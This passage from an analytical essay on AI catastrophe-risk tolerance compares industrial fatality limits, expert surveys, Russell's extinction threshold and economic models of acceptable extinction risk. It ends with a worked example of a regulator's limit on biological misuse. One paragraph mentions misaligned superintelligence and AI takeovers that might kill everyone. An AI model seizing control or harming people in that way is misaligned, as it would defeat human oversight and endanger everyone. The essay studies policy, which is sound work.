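To keep its total risk of catastrophe to 1% over ten years, the industry would have to hold each of the six developers to about 1 in 6,000 a year. A seventh developer would reduce everyone's share. No authority currently divides a limit among AI developers the way a parent company can among its divisions.

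### Safety lines extended to a million deaths

Regulators' F-N lines give some idea of what a consistent limit would look like for much larger disasters. A line with a slope of 1 through the UK point, one accident with 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years, is F = 0.01/N. The Dutch line was F = 10^-3/N^2.

| Line | 1,000 or more deaths | 1 million or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK point, extended with slope 1 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100 million a year (10^-8) |
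| Hong Kong upper line | 1 in a million | None accepted (cut-off at 1,000 deaths) |
| Dutch line | 1 in a billion | 1 in a quadrillion (10^-15) |

The Dutch figure also amounts to a ban, because no developer could show that its risk was as low as one such accident in about 70,000 times the age of the universe. At a million deaths, the UK and Dutch lines differ by a factor of ten million, so the choice of slope matters far more than the starting point.

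Regulators drew these lines for single sites, and Britain's HSE doubts that its criterion is valid for events that could kill millions. An AI developer also differs from a chemical plant because people all over the world use its models. One way to allow for this is to compare the AI industry with the whole chemical industry. If all of Britain's 1,400 major-hazard sites were at the extended UK limit, the chance of an accident at any of them killing a million people would be 1 in 70,000 per year.

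### What 272 experts expected

The best recent estimates to compare with these lines come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided the probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030.

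The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%, and every risk stayed above 5%.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. That is two million times the extended UK limit for a single site, and about 1,500 times the limit for all 1,400 sites together.

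That comparison exaggerates the gap, because an event could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. At Howard's rate of $10 million per death, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold. The extended UK line permits an event with 10,000 deaths once in a million years. The experts' 2.1% a year is still about 21,000 times that frequency.

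Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarize beliefs rather than tested frequencies. They did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen, and the risks probably overlap, so adding the percentages would be wrong. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

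However, the permitted frequency falls along with the estimate. At 800 million deaths, the extended UK line permits one event in 80 billion years, and even the lowest tournament estimate is around a million times higher. A developer could argue that the lines are far too strict for a technology as useful as AI, but it could not plausibly argue that its industry meets them.

### The case for a stated limit

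Koessler and colleagues want developers to state risk thresholds, meaning limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might require that criminals' use of its model raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

The most persuasive argument for a stated tolerance is that a company that has already spent billions on a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable, and a limit written beforehand makes that harder. Measuring risks in a common unit would also help a developer divide its safety budget. Without one, its hacking threshold might permit a 1% yearly chance of mass deaths while its biology threshold permitted 0.01%, and nobody would notice that the next dollar would do more good in cybersecurity.

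They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Exceeding the risk threshold would not automatically stop a project, but it might trigger more testing by outsiders, or a duty to notify the board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the project.

This resembles a firm using its tolerance curve to decide which risks go to the board. The weakness is that executives can easily overrule a limit that only informs them, especially when a competitor is about to release something similar. Deciding in advance what happens when the limit is exceeded, such as giving a regulator the right to a veto, would keep most of the benefit without treating the estimate as exact.

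In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year. He concludes that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and that current AI systems are therefore 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

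Those multiples imply that AI now has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Over a century that adds up to about 10%, which is close to several of the leaders' forecasts. If Amodei's 25% referred to extinction within ten years, the risk from AI would be at least three million times higher than Russell's standard allows.

Russell's figure is looser than the regulators' lines, even if it may sound impossibly strict. Extending the UK line to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, at least 800 times stricter than Russell's figure. His figure requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, though extinction would kill vastly more people.

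### The case against

The lack of past cases is a serious objection to any such number. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty would make that easier.

Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among people who never see the total. For a biological attack, five assessors could each judge how much a model helps with one step: conceiving the attack, or acquiring, multiplying, formulating or releasing the agent. This makes it harder to steer the result toward a limit. But errors multiply, so if all five guesses were twice too high, the combined estimate would be 32 times too high.

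Another objection is that company leaders have no authority to accept this risk. The example firm's executives can accept a chance of losing the owners' money because the owners appointed them, but nobody appointed Altman or Amodei to accept a chance of death on behalf of people in other countries. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds, and Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

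This is a good reason not to give leaders the last word, but they should still state a tolerance, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk on other people's behalf. If it published that level, a government could at least reject it.

Leaders also reply that someone else would build the same thing if they held back. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He also told NDTV that one chief executive had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. If this second-hand account is right, at least one leader would prefer a large disaster soon to a much larger one later.

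Like the marginal risk argument, this one is somewhat persuasive for a single company, but it removes any limit on risk if every company adopts it. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers measure their risk against what they expect competitors to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The limits Amodei proposed depend on coordination across the industry and don't bind Anthropic alone (Umoh, 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*).

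A conditional limit can still be coherent. A developer could publish the risk it would accept if all its main competitors signed the same limit, and the higher risk it would accept if they did not. The gap between the two numbers would show how much danger the developer attributes to competition and give a government a good idea of what an enforceable agreement was worth.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

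A decision analyst would object that all these limits leave out the benefits of AI. The economist Charles Jones tries to include them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and asks how large the risk of extinction could be before society should refuse AI.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is above 1, no amount of money can raise well-being past a certain maximum.

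In the simplest version of the model, AI adds a constant risk of extinction, δ, for every year that it speeds up growth. Society should keep using it until

v = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 in the United States, so v is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10.

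With γ at 1, v rises so slowly that people would have to become 55 times richer first, which would take 40 years and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, a 57% rise in income is enough, and the chance of extinction is 4%. If δ were 2%, g/δ would be 5, already below 6, so society should not start. Jones stresses that the 1% and 2% values of δ are invented.

Another version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which society adopts the AI, and either everyone dies at once or the benefits follow. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

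| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum possible well-being, so infinite wealth could add only one-seventh. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway. The remaining half, one-fourteenth of the maximum, is the 7.1%. The risk tolerance coefficient, R, puts the same kind of ceiling on a firm's gambles, above which no reward is large enough to justify the risk.

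Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. If AI doubled life expectancy to 200 years, a risk of more than one in four could be worth taking. So if Amodei's 25% meant extinction, someone with a γ of 2 or 3 could justify it only if AI brought a medical revolution as well as rapid growth.

The gamble also leaves out the option to wait, although Jones acknowledges that delay might be best if it made AI safer. As a rough estimate from the equations, with γ at 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, postponing AI by five years would be worthwhile if it cut a 25% risk of extinction to 24%. A leader who believed the risk was 25% would therefore have a strong reason to wait if doing so reduced it even slightly, assuming nobody else went ahead in the meantime.

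### A stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner reach much lower figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised 2026). They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that people discount the future at 3% a year. With γ at 1, a planner acting for humanity would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the figure is 0.28%. (Their text gives this as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.28%.) With γ at 2, it is about 0.001%.

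Most of the difference from Jones comes from how good they assume life already is. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for consumption, whereas Jones values it at $250,000. Substituting Jones's value of life raises their 0.28% to about 16%.

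The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence for a near-zero tolerance. But Jones's model may also be too lenient, because it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, since nobody would be left to recover.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes this work from the other side, for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. That objection applies more to the forecasts than to Jones's table, which is about the chance of extinction itself. If only half of AI takeovers killed everyone, society could accept twice the chance of a takeover.

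More importantly, Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk and who may feel pressure to go ahead. A leader with a γ of 1 could coherently accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while most of the people bearing that risk, with a γ of 2 or 3, would refuse anything above 5%.

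### What the public would accept

Axios says almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a journalist's judgment, not a survey result, though it is hard to dispute for a plane. But passengers can choose another flight, and flying doesn't offer them a chance of living to 200.

A survey could ask people directly how much catastrophic risk they would accept, but it would have to present the benefits and the risk together. It would also have the same problems as asking executives, such as people giving different answers to equivalent questions and reacting more to the disaster than to its probability. Few people have experience choosing between a risk of one in 10,000 and one in a million. Pollsters could ask each person the question in several ways, using yearly and ten-year probabilities, and report how much the answers differed.

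The answer would also depend on who was asked. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra income does more for them. A survey of Americans might therefore produce a stricter limit than a survey of the world, although people everywhere would bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest public consultation, which the US nuclear regulator used in setting its safety goals. Consultation would let people hear the arguments before they answered.

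### Writing a limit down

Suppose that, after such a consultation, a regulator allowed the whole industry a 0.1% chance over ten years of an event that kills a million people or more, with proportionally lower limits for larger events. If six developers shared this equally, each developer's limit would be 1 in 60,000 a year across all its models. That is still about 1,700 times looser than the extended UK line.

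Each developer would then need to estimate its own risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use one developer's models for a biological attack, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them. One person a year gets through on average, so the chance that this person kills a million people must be below 1 in 60,000. One careful analyst might put that chance at 1 in a million, and another at 1 in 10,000. The developer would meet the tolerance under the first estimate but not the second.

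The regulator could tell the developer to use the higher estimate until it had better evidence, just as OpenAI treats a model as over a capability threshold when it can't rule that out. The safeguards would then have to let through no more than one attempt in 6,000, instead of one in 1,000. Engineers could work toward that target even if nobody was sure of the 1 in 10,000. Outsiders would learn whether the limit was binding the first time a profitable model exceeded it.
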